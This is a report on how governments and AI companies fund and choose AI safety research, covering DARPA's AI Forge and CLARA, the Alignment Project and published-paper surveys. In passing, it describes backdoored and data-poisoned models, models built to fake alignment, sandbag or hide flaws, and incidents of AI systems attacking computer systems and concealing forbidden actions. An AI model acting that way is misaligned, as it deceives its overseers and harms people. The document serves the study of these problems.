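On 1 June 2026, DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme it had developed with NSF. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that works with AI companies on testing, collaborated on the programme. The White House had called for such a programme in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

In *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants, DARPA argues that the armed forces need AI systems they can rely on when lives are at stake. It says the research problems involved "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry doesn't concentrate on them and they remain underfunded. This is close to an official statement of the starvation claim.

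The claim is plausible, but DARPA offers no figures to support it. DARPA also has an interest in making it, because a manager who wants money for research has to show that industry won't do the work alone, as Stowsky observed of earlier defense programmes. Eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. The companies knew better than anyone what they were neglecting, but they also stood to gain if the government paid for research they could use. Nobody at the workshop had much reason to dispute the claim.

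Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, gives a more practical reason for the gap. AI companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities have researchers who can spend a long time on a deep problem. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), Marge argues that some research needs both and is difficult to pursue in either place alone. On this account, a university group with a generous grant might still be unable to study a large model because no company will give it access. AI Forge therefore offers access to models and computing power as well as money.

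### Fifteen research challenges

The guide sets out five challenges in each of three areas, the first of which is interpretability. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to a model's answer. DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms caused the answer and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It also wants ways to investigate, without seeing inside the model, failures that appear only after a long series of interactions. Such a failure might originate in a small error many steps earlier.

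Experts can't explain every model by hand, so another challenge is to automate the work. The software could produce fluent explanations that have little to do with what the model did, and DARPA wants continuous checks to catch these. The fourth interpretability challenge is to explain why agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps, took a series of actions. This would require reconstructing their goals, plans and memory. The fifth is to judge AI-generated science when the AI's knowledge exceeds that of human experts and no quick experiment can settle the question.

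The second area, AI control, covers ways to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend as the systems become more capable.

The third area, adversarial robustness, covers deliberate attacks. Altering a small number of files in an enormous training set can give a model a hidden flaw that appears only in certain circumstances. Nobody can check every file, so DARPA wants ways to limit the influence of bad data and detect its effects. It also wants defenses against attackers who probe a system repeatedly and learn from the results, including AI attackers that make thousands of attempts a second. Two other challenges are protecting groups of agents when an attacker has taken over some members, and protecting systems that keep learning from new data, which an attacker could corrupt a little at a time. The last challenge is to develop robustness tests that officials can trust when deciding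 whether to use a system.

Some of this research has a market. HiddenLayer already sells software that detects attacks on AI systems, so a better defense against persistent attackers could find customers quickly. DARPA's description fits the testing challenge better, because a neutral test helps every developer, including those whose products do badly on it. The description also fits the causal work on interpretability, which would produce the kind of shared knowledge that Arrow expected firms to underfund.

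### Open results, but only a year to get them

Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project. Companies may join as partners with approval from Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the competitions, but national laboratories can't take part. These rules come from *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. At the Technology Reinvestment Project, by contrast, a university needed a corporate partner before it could apply.

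Researchers in DARPA's AI Forge programme should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the software. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that DARPA sent out before the first competition, told universities that wouldn't share their intellectual property not to respond. By contrast, an SBIR firm can keep its data and software private for 20 years, and NSF reviewers want to know how the firm will stop rivals from copying its product.

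A project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the programme's governing council. In the first cycle, its budget could not exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Applicants listed cloud computing separately, with no fixed limit, so a project that needs a lot of computing could cost the government considerably more. DARPA had earlier suggested budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or higher.

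The funder doesn't apply a commercial test, but it still limits projects to 12 months. In Budish and colleagues' study of cancer drugs, companies neglected research that took many years to pay off. The 12-month limit could have the same effect on research into whether a safety test predicts how a system behaves over several years of use. It is better suited to work such as a study of a particular model, which can be out of date within a year. Teams can apply again, because the organisers expect to hold a new competition about every six months. But DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges just as often, so a team can't be sure its subject will still be on it.

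Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so universities do part of the selection themselves. A research office may have to choose between a robustness group with Army contracts and a theorist who has never worked with the military. The council then invites some applicants to present at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If it made eight at the first-cycle limit, they would cost $12 million, excluding computing costs, and at least seven of the 15 challenges would get no project that year.

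Commercial concerns still appear in the documents. In its request for information, DARPA asked universities about their partnerships with defense companies and their record of moving technology into use, giving licensed inventions and SBIR collaborations as examples. It wanted this information for a list of interested universities, so the answers may have had little influence on which projects it will fund. When applicants asked whether they would have to share the cost, the organisers referred them to the award criteria.

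In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By October DARPA had announced no awards and was still reporting only the nearly 130 replies to its request for information. The replies are good evidence that universities want the money, but weaker evidence of a backlog of good projects, because a university could reply in eight pages without committing to anything.

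### What a national security test leaves out

AI Forge requires each proposal to address one of the challenges that officials and companies agreed on. This mission test is broad enough to admit work that would do badly in most commercial competitions, such as research on what causes a model's decisions. The challenge on AI-generated science is only loosely connected to defense, and hospitals and chemistry laboratories could use the results as easily as the Army could.

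Harms with no bearing on national security are harder to fit into AI Forge's 15 challenges. A team that wanted to stop people from making intimate images of others without consent would have trouble finding a suitable one. A team studying accidents among many AI systems would have the same trouble, because the challenge on groups of agents concerns attackers who take over some of them, and trading programs can cause a crash together without any attacker. The challenges also don't cover how rival countries' military AI systems might escalate a crisis, even though that is clearly a matter of national security.

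A mission test can also rest on the assumption that the customer will use the technology. In its challenge on systems that keep learning, DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such systems secure. That is a reasonable request from a military agency, but it doesn't cover research into whether the armed forces should use these systems at all.

The rules also restrict who can lead or work on a project. Project leaders and their deputies must be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can work on a project, even as its technical lead, but need approval before the pitch stage. Independent safety laboratories can't lead a project.

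DARPA hopes to reduce the technical risk until AI companies are willing to invest in the same research themselves. Aghion and colleagues recommend roughly this sequence, with open research first and private development later. DARPA also tells companies that AI Forge can strengthen their reputation in national security, give them access to university talent and let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems. Nobody has to name a customer at the start, but a project that never interests a company will need another public funder when its 12 months are up.

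### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads an international alignment research fund that started in 2025. The fund gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers from any discipline could apply, including cognitive science and computer science. They didn't have to show that their work would help the armed forces or lead to a product.

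The fund is supported by British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. A pooled fund is a sensible answer to the problem Arrow described, because each company may be willing to pay part of the cost of a discovery if its rivals contribute too.

The companies' money also makes it harder to tell how much research the fund has added, because the companies might have spent some of it on safety anyway. Researchers who hope for a second grant may hesitate to criticize a company that helped pay for the first. Public bodies and a separate advisory board reduce that risk but don't remove it.

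Researchers with a commercial idea can also seek private investment through the project. This is optional, so a team can look for investors if it finds it has a useful monitoring tool, or simply publish if it has a theorem. The Technology Reinvestment Project, by contrast, required every development team to make a case for commercial success before starting work.

Four Canadian grants from the fund each provide 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert help, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute.

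One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, deals with failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Suppose model A fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations and model B once in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations with each has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in either, and will probably conclude they are equally safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in model B, the tester would need about three million conversations. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use to estimate the chances of rare events.

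Anyone who tests AI systems could use such a method without buying it from Jiang. A company could sell a testing service based on it, but so could its competitors. Another grant went to Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, who uses game theory to look for provable limits on bad behaviour when several AI agents work together. This work is much closer to the theory of multi-agent failure that would fail a commercial test, and unlike AI Forge's challenge on groups of agents, it doesn't depend on an attacker.

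The other two projects are even further from a product. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether corrective training after release can reliably fix a model's unwanted behavior or whether developers need more basic safeguards. The physicist Yonatan Kahn is generating artificial data from simulated particle physics. Because Kahn knows exactly how the data was produced, researchers can check whether a model trained on it has learned the underlying causes or only surface patterns.

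By August 2026, the Alignment Project had closed applications and had not held a second round. The UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The first round therefore shows that governments can fund this research without a commercial test, but not that they will keep doing so. Myers found that scientists whom the National Institutes of Health had drawn to a new topic gradually returned to their earlier work within four to five years. A single grant of one or two years may keep researchers on a new topic for less time.

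### CLARA and the search for guarantees

DARPA is also paying teams to build AI systems that can prove their answers. Its CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Machine learning handles a wide range of problems but often can't justify its answers. Automated reasoning derives answers from written rules, so a person can check each step, but it works on fewer kinds of problems. AI companies usually attach a separate reasoning tool to a language model, which gives only weak assurance, according to DARPA's *CLARA*. CLARA teams have to build the reasoning into the learning itself.

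In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), gave applicants the example of a targeting system with a built-in rule against attacking anything too close to a school bus. An officer could read the rule, see how the system had applied it and correct it if necessary.

Reasoning of this kind can need an impossible amount of computing. A complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements would have 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that don't affect each other, separate tables for each group need only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, entries in total. The method depends on finding such groups, and one applicant pointed out that in practice the structure is often unknown or keeps changing. DARPA (2026), in its published answers to applicants, agreed that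 learning the structure would be one of the programme's technical challenges.

A CLARA award pays up to $2 million over 24 months, with 15 months for a feasibility study and nine for a proof of concept. Universities can apply, and teams should release their software as open source. CLARA teams must pay for computing out of the award, unlike AI Forge teams. DARPA may require some recipients of prototype agreements to share the cost.

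The conditions for success are technical. In the first phase, a team has to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. Its system must produce answers that a computer can verify, make no more errors than the best existing system and run in a reasonable time. A commercial reviewer would probably welcome all of this, but would also ask who would pay for a proof. DARPA asks only that the team test its method on a problem relevant to defense, which can include logistics or medicine. Grosof's briefing mentions a commercial community as a possible next step after the programme.

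DARPA also tries to make the teams useful to each other. It holds two competitions in which the teams solve a common problem and can use everyone's tools. The best team in each earns a small payment, and the two payments total no more than $60,000. One applicant suggested rewarding the teams whose components the winner had used, and DARPA said it might do so but wanted to keep the rules simple. This is a small example of the multitask problem, because a team has less reason to spend a week making its software easy for others to use if only the winner is paid.

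DARPA (2026) amended the rules for its CLARA program to set a planned start date of 22 June 2026. In November, New Mexico State University announced in a news release carried by Targeted News Service that two of its professors were leading one of ten teams funded by DARPA to build AI that people can trust with life-or-death decisions. This is probably a CLARA award, because one of the professors, Son Tran, specializes in automated reasoning. If it is, and all ten teams receive the maximum, the awards will total $20 million.

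### Other programmes for basic safety research

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has given its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. The programme aims to describe mathematically an AI system's environment and what counts as safe there, then let the system act only if a separate program can check a proof that the action is safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification, category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), and how people and institutions would use such systems. ARIA still listed funding for the programme as open in September 2026.

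A small firm would be unlikely to win an SBIR award for category theory. But Safeguarded AI might lead to products for power grids or factories, where a company would pay a lot for a guarantee against failure. The public would pay for the mathematics long before anyone could sell a service based on it, as with seL4, the operating system core that DARPA used in its work on drones.

DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work or fail. Developers now mostly discover this by trial and error. DARPA has also awarded $1.8 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks that could help guarantee that language models are accurate and robust, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

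NSF has funded safety research both with and without a commercial test. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme offered $20 million across rounds in 2023 and 2024 for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Reviewers considered intellectual merit and broader impacts, as for NSF's other research grants, but not commercial potential, which is scored in SBIR proposals. A method for detecting hidden reasoning could therefore have won a research grant in the same year that NSF's small business reviewers rejected it.

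### How the rules and budgets compare

The table sets three of the programmes beside NSF's larger small business award.

| Programme | Money per project | Length | Who can lead | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle, plus computing | 12 months | US universities and military academies | Value to national security |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | One year for the Canadian grants, with a possible second | Researchers in any discipline | Progress in alignment |
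| CLARA | Up to $2 million, including computing | 24 months | Universities and other research organisations | Technical targets and relevance to defense |
| NSF SBIR, Phase II | Up to $1.25 million | Usually two years | Small firms | Scientific merit, benefit to society and commercial potential |

A single safety project can thus get about as much money without a commercial test as with one, but total funding without the test is much smaller. The five programs without one add up to about $167 million, assuming that AI Forge makes ten awards in a year at its first-cycle limit, CLARA spends $20 million, and a pound is worth $1.30. That sum includes the first round of the Alignment Project and the full budgets of Safeguarded AI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Even if governments and their partners spent all of it in a single year, it would be less than 4% of the $4.4 billion that GAO reported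 for SBIR and STTR in fiscal year 2024.

Most SBIR money was never meant for AI, so that figure doesn't measure how much funding the commercial test keeps from safety research. SBIR pays for batteries, medical devices, aircraft coatings and whatever else the participating agencies need, and the total depends on the size of their research budgets. Agencies would still need these products if Congress abolished the commercial test. If Congress abolished SBIR altogether, the money would return to the agencies' general research budgets, where AI safety would have to compete with everything else.

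A better measure would be the number of good proposals that nobody funds. The organisers of AI Forge and the Alignment Project could publish how many rejected proposals their reviewers considered good enough to support. Researchers could then follow those teams for a few years to see whether they found other funding or gave up the work. If most of the good proposals found money elsewhere, the small public budgets would matter much less than the 4% suggests.

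The programmes also differ in how long a researcher can count on them. SBIR and STTR have a fixed share of agency research budgets until September 2031. Public funding for non-commercial safety research has no fixed share and comes from individual programmes that an agency can close, redirect or not repeat, as the UK AI Security Institute expected to do in 2026. A doctoral student who starts work this year on a theory of how AI agents fail together would probably need successive grants from several of these programmes to finish it.

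## What AI companies research and what they leave out

AI companies pay for their own safety research, so their publications show which kinds of work they consider worth funding. This is only indirect evidence about public funding, because no grant reviewer chose these projects and a large AI company can use a finding in its own models, whereas a small firm with an SBIR award has to find a buyer. If even large companies don't research an area, a small firm will probably struggle to make a commercial case for it. But work that is useful to a large company may still have no outside customer.

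### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included only work on large-scale accidents or misuse, which ruled out papers on topics such as removing personal data from a model. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, then predicted how much attention the companies would give each category over the next few years.

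| Area | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 31 (39%) | Little or no decline |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Little or no decline |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Little or no decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Little or no decline |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 (4%) | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Continued neglect |
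| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 (3%) | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Continued neglect |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

Model organisms of misalignment are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving users, so they can study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers experiment on mice to learn about people.

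The largest category fits Arrow's argument well, because customers pay for a more helpful chatbot. But the category also includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that pay off soonest, so even this category could have underfunded parts.

Companies' interpretability research is harder to explain by the prospect of sales. Anthropic produced roughly two thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the company's values and history more than any general business incentive.

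These figures are more than two years old and were incomplete from the start. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a web post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability work. He listed three papers, two blog posts and two more papers that would count under a broad definition. Adding all seven would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30% and lower human feedback's to 36%, so the order at the top of the table wouldn't change. The order at the bottom is much less certain, since one missed paper would double the count for model organisms.

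Companies also publish in different forms. The website *safety blogs* tracks how much of the three companies' output concerns safety, and it had to compare 59 OpenAI blog posts going back to 2016 with 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Anthropic's interpretability team puts some results in informal notes because it is unlikely ever to write papers about them (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Those results can still be useful. The October 2026 note, for example, describes a better way to read the concepts inside a model and links to free code.

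Most AI companies publish very little scientific research. The Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu, 2026) describes a study of 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. Over half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the reporter that a drug company can patent what it publishes, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. A research category with no company papers could therefore mean that companies didn't do the work or that they kept it to themselves. Delaney and colleagues suspected secrecy especially in robustness, because publishing a defense can help attackers get around it.

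Counting papers also gives careful and careless work equal weight. A pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found that none of the alignment papers examined had independent verification. Some areas with many papers may therefore contain fewer dependable results than the totals suggest.

### Three reasons for a company to pay

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives.

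The first is reputation. A company known for safety can attract customers and skilled staff more easily, and avoiding public failures protects its reputation. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its new Bing chatbot threatened users, which a more robust system might not have done.

Regulation gives companies a reason to do research that helps them comply, but it can also discourage research. If governments plan to require explanations of AI decisions, a company that understands its models will have an advantage. But if governments are waiting until such explanations are possible, progress in interpretability could bring the rules sooner.

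The third incentive is that some safety research also makes a product more useful. Robustness lets a company sell AI for surgery or driving, and start-ups such as HiddenLayer have found customers for robustness tools too. But removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons doesn't make it more useful to an ordinary customer.

All three incentives favour safety evaluations, but not necessarily good ones. A company that designs its own test may make it too easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because companies may prefer testers who go easy on them. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and charities should support evaluations however much companies spend on them.

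By the same reasoning, they predicted that companies would keep neglecting three areas. Work on model organisms could alarm the public and give regulators evidence for new rules. It could also make a company easier to sue, since a court might find that the company knew about a danger. In multi-agent safety, it may be impossible to tell whose system caused a failure, so no company can protect its reputation by preventing it. Rival companies might also have to test their systems together, which could raise competition-law concerns. Safety by design would take many years and might mean replacing deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, which has no developed alternative.

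The three incentives don't settle how to classify every research area, though. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control wasn't listed as neglected, given that it had no papers and little obvious commercial value. Delaney and colleagues found nothing in control research that conflicted with a company's interests, and they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. Another analyst could reasonably have classified it as neglected.

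### Which neglected areas companies took up

The forecast has been least accurate about model organisms. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods, lists many built since 2024. Some contain a secret trigger for bad behaviour, some pretend to accept their training, and others deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Outside researchers built several, but Anthropic's staff worked on some of the best known.

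Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did. *AuditBench* makes the task harder by training models not to reveal their flaws when asked, because a model that reveals them is a poor stand-in for one that conceals them. There is now much more of this research than the single paper in the earlier count.

The forecast looks better for safety by design. The web page of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, features work on "provable inference" and on using language models to verify software at a much larger scale. This work is similar to the DARPA research on vehicle software that comes with a proof. But proving that an ordinary program meets its specification is much easier than proving that a large neural network will behave safely. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme aims more directly at the harder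 goal.

Multi-agent safety is the hardest area to judge, partly because the original count of zero was too low. Google DeepMind had already developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems, but the search missed it because the title contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues also expected the subject to become more relevant as companies sold AI agents. A company now has good reason to study how its own agents work together, because customers will notice if they don't. It has less reason to study a crash that its agents and a rival's cause together. A new count would need to separate these two kinds of research, because a rapid increase in work on companies' own agents could hide continued neglect of failures involving several companies. Some company money does fund research on those shared failures through the Alignment Project.

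Companies have also paid more attention to power-seeking, honesty and control, as Delaney and colleagues expected. They predicted that companies would study power-seeking more once their systems began to misbehave in practice, and companies have since had real cases to investigate. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use, according to its *Alignment* team's web page. The team also works on safety structures around the models, which is also an aim of control research.

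### Changed incentives or personal values

Anthropic's work on model organisms could mean that its incentives changed, or that those incentives never fully explained its research. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis. Reducing large risks from AI was an important motive for all three companies when they began, but the researchers couldn't tell which research areas this motive would lead them to favour. They also thought that profit might matter more as the sums at stake grew.

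Incentives had changed by late 2026, because AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A company that sells such systems has to explain to customers and regulators what went wrong, and it can use model organisms to practise finding the cause. The legal argument may also have changed, because ignorance is a weaker defense once such incidents are widely known.

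But the timing suggests that values mattered first. Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work by early 2024, well before those incidents, when the three incentives seemed to discourage it. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had described a plan to cover a wide range of scenarios, including some in which building a safe system is extremely difficult. A firm that cared only about its next product would have little reason to prepare for those. Amodei, the company's chief executive, similarly supported interpretability as a way to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

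Statements like these can also help a company recruit, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Employees' choices are slightly better evidence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes moving from a philanthropic funder of AI safety research, where he led a team studying the risks of advanced AI, to a job helping design the character of Anthropic's models. People with that background will probably propose some projects that a sales department wouldn't. A company can also increase its safety research partly by hiring people who would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere.

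Companies that compete for similar customers also differ a great deal on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest grade overall and in five of the six categories. Mistral, the leading European AI company, came last even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety. This is evidence against a simple link between regulation and safety effort, but the comparison is imperfect because European rules also apply to American companies that sell there. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades cover much more than research.

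Both explanations are probably right, with values explaining more of the early work and changed incentives more of its growth. If so, companies do more safety research than a commercial test would approve, because reviewers who score commercial potential have no reason to credit a founder's belief that a problem matters. Research that depends on such beliefs is also insecure, because a company can change its leaders or run short of money.

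### Harms that appear when people use AI

The 80 papers mostly concern what developers can do to a model before releasing it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens after release. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

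They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. Only 4% of all the company papers and 6% of all the university papers contained any of these words. The table shows the main areas, with each paper counted as the fraction of its authors who worked at the institutions in the study.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
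|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All high-risk areas, including some not shown | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Economic theory predicts that companies will concentrate on problems that affect their own products, and the first and third rows support this. Companies gave accuracy twice as large a share of their papers as universities did, and a chatbot that invents facts annoys the customer who pays for it. They gave misinformation, which often harms people who never used the chatbot, only about a third of the universities' share. The numbers are small, though, so a few more papers would narrow the gap.

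But universities neglected these areas too. About 94% of their papers mentioned none of them, even though most university researchers don't have to show that a grant will lead to a product. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability overall (16%) than universities did (12%). If commercial pressure were the whole explanation, universities should have differed much more from companies.

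Some of the shortage is due to the search terms. For medicine, they included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper about patients and doctors. But only about a quarter of the medical papers it found were safety research, which suggests that studies of medical harm were even rarer than the table shows.

Strauss and colleagues partly blame a focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. They argue that this focus draws researchers toward the model itself and away from the products people use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that research on advanced AI risks and research on present harms such as bias formed largely separate networks, with about 83% of connections between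 work of the same kind. Since the conferences include university research, company profits can't fully explain the split.

Outside researchers also lack data, because usually only the company can see what people ask its chatbot, how it answers and when it fails. Strauss and colleagues add that universities often get access only if the company can approve what they publish. Companies now make over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and increasingly withhold details such as the size of the training data.

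This cause overlaps with the commercial one, because detailed records could help people sue a company, which gives it a financial reason to keep them private. Removing a commercial test from a grant wouldn't change that. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers access to records of how their systems behave, with more access for accredited auditors and legal protection for companies that take part. They work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, so they were likely to favour this solution, but the proposal would address a problem that research money can't.

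Some companies have begun to share data voluntarily. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 users hoped for and feared from AI. Its Societal Impacts team also offers a dataset on its web page for independent research on how people use the company's models. This is better than nothing, but the company still chooses which data outsiders see.

### Research that must help within 18 months

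Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of fully explaining how a neural network works. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team still does some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

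This looks like the impatience that Budish and colleagues found in drug companies, but Lindsey's reasons concern safety, not revenue. Developers often check on a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team wants to detect bad behaviour from the model's internal activity instead. It also investigates incidents, often by working out what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule.

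Tools that translate this activity into words already support monitors that Anthropic uses in its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Such monitors could also help Anthropic sell its models by reassuring customers, so revenue may have played a part even though the stated reasons don't mention it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence was Anthropic's research on whether a model had detected that it was being tested. The two competitors might both have responded to the market, but they might equally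 have learned from the same research.

A short horizon and a commercial motive can lead to different choices. The Technology Reinvestment Project required commercial success but allowed five years for it, compared with 18 months in Anthropic's plan. A researcher who expects dangerous AI systems soon could reject a five-year project even with unlimited public money, because the results might arrive too late. In the terms of the cancer drug model, society itself would then have a reason to be impatient. But a project that could prevent an accident next month would fail a commercial test if nobody would pay for it.

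Public funders can favour quick results too, as AI Forge does with its 12-month projects. If they and the companies all choose work that will help soon, slow research could go unfunded even if no one applies a commercial test. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well placed to do interpretability research because much of it doesn't need the largest models. A public programme could therefore support some of the long-term work that the companies have cut back. But Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Before paying for another attempt, a public funder would need some reason to think that more time or a different method would produce a better result.
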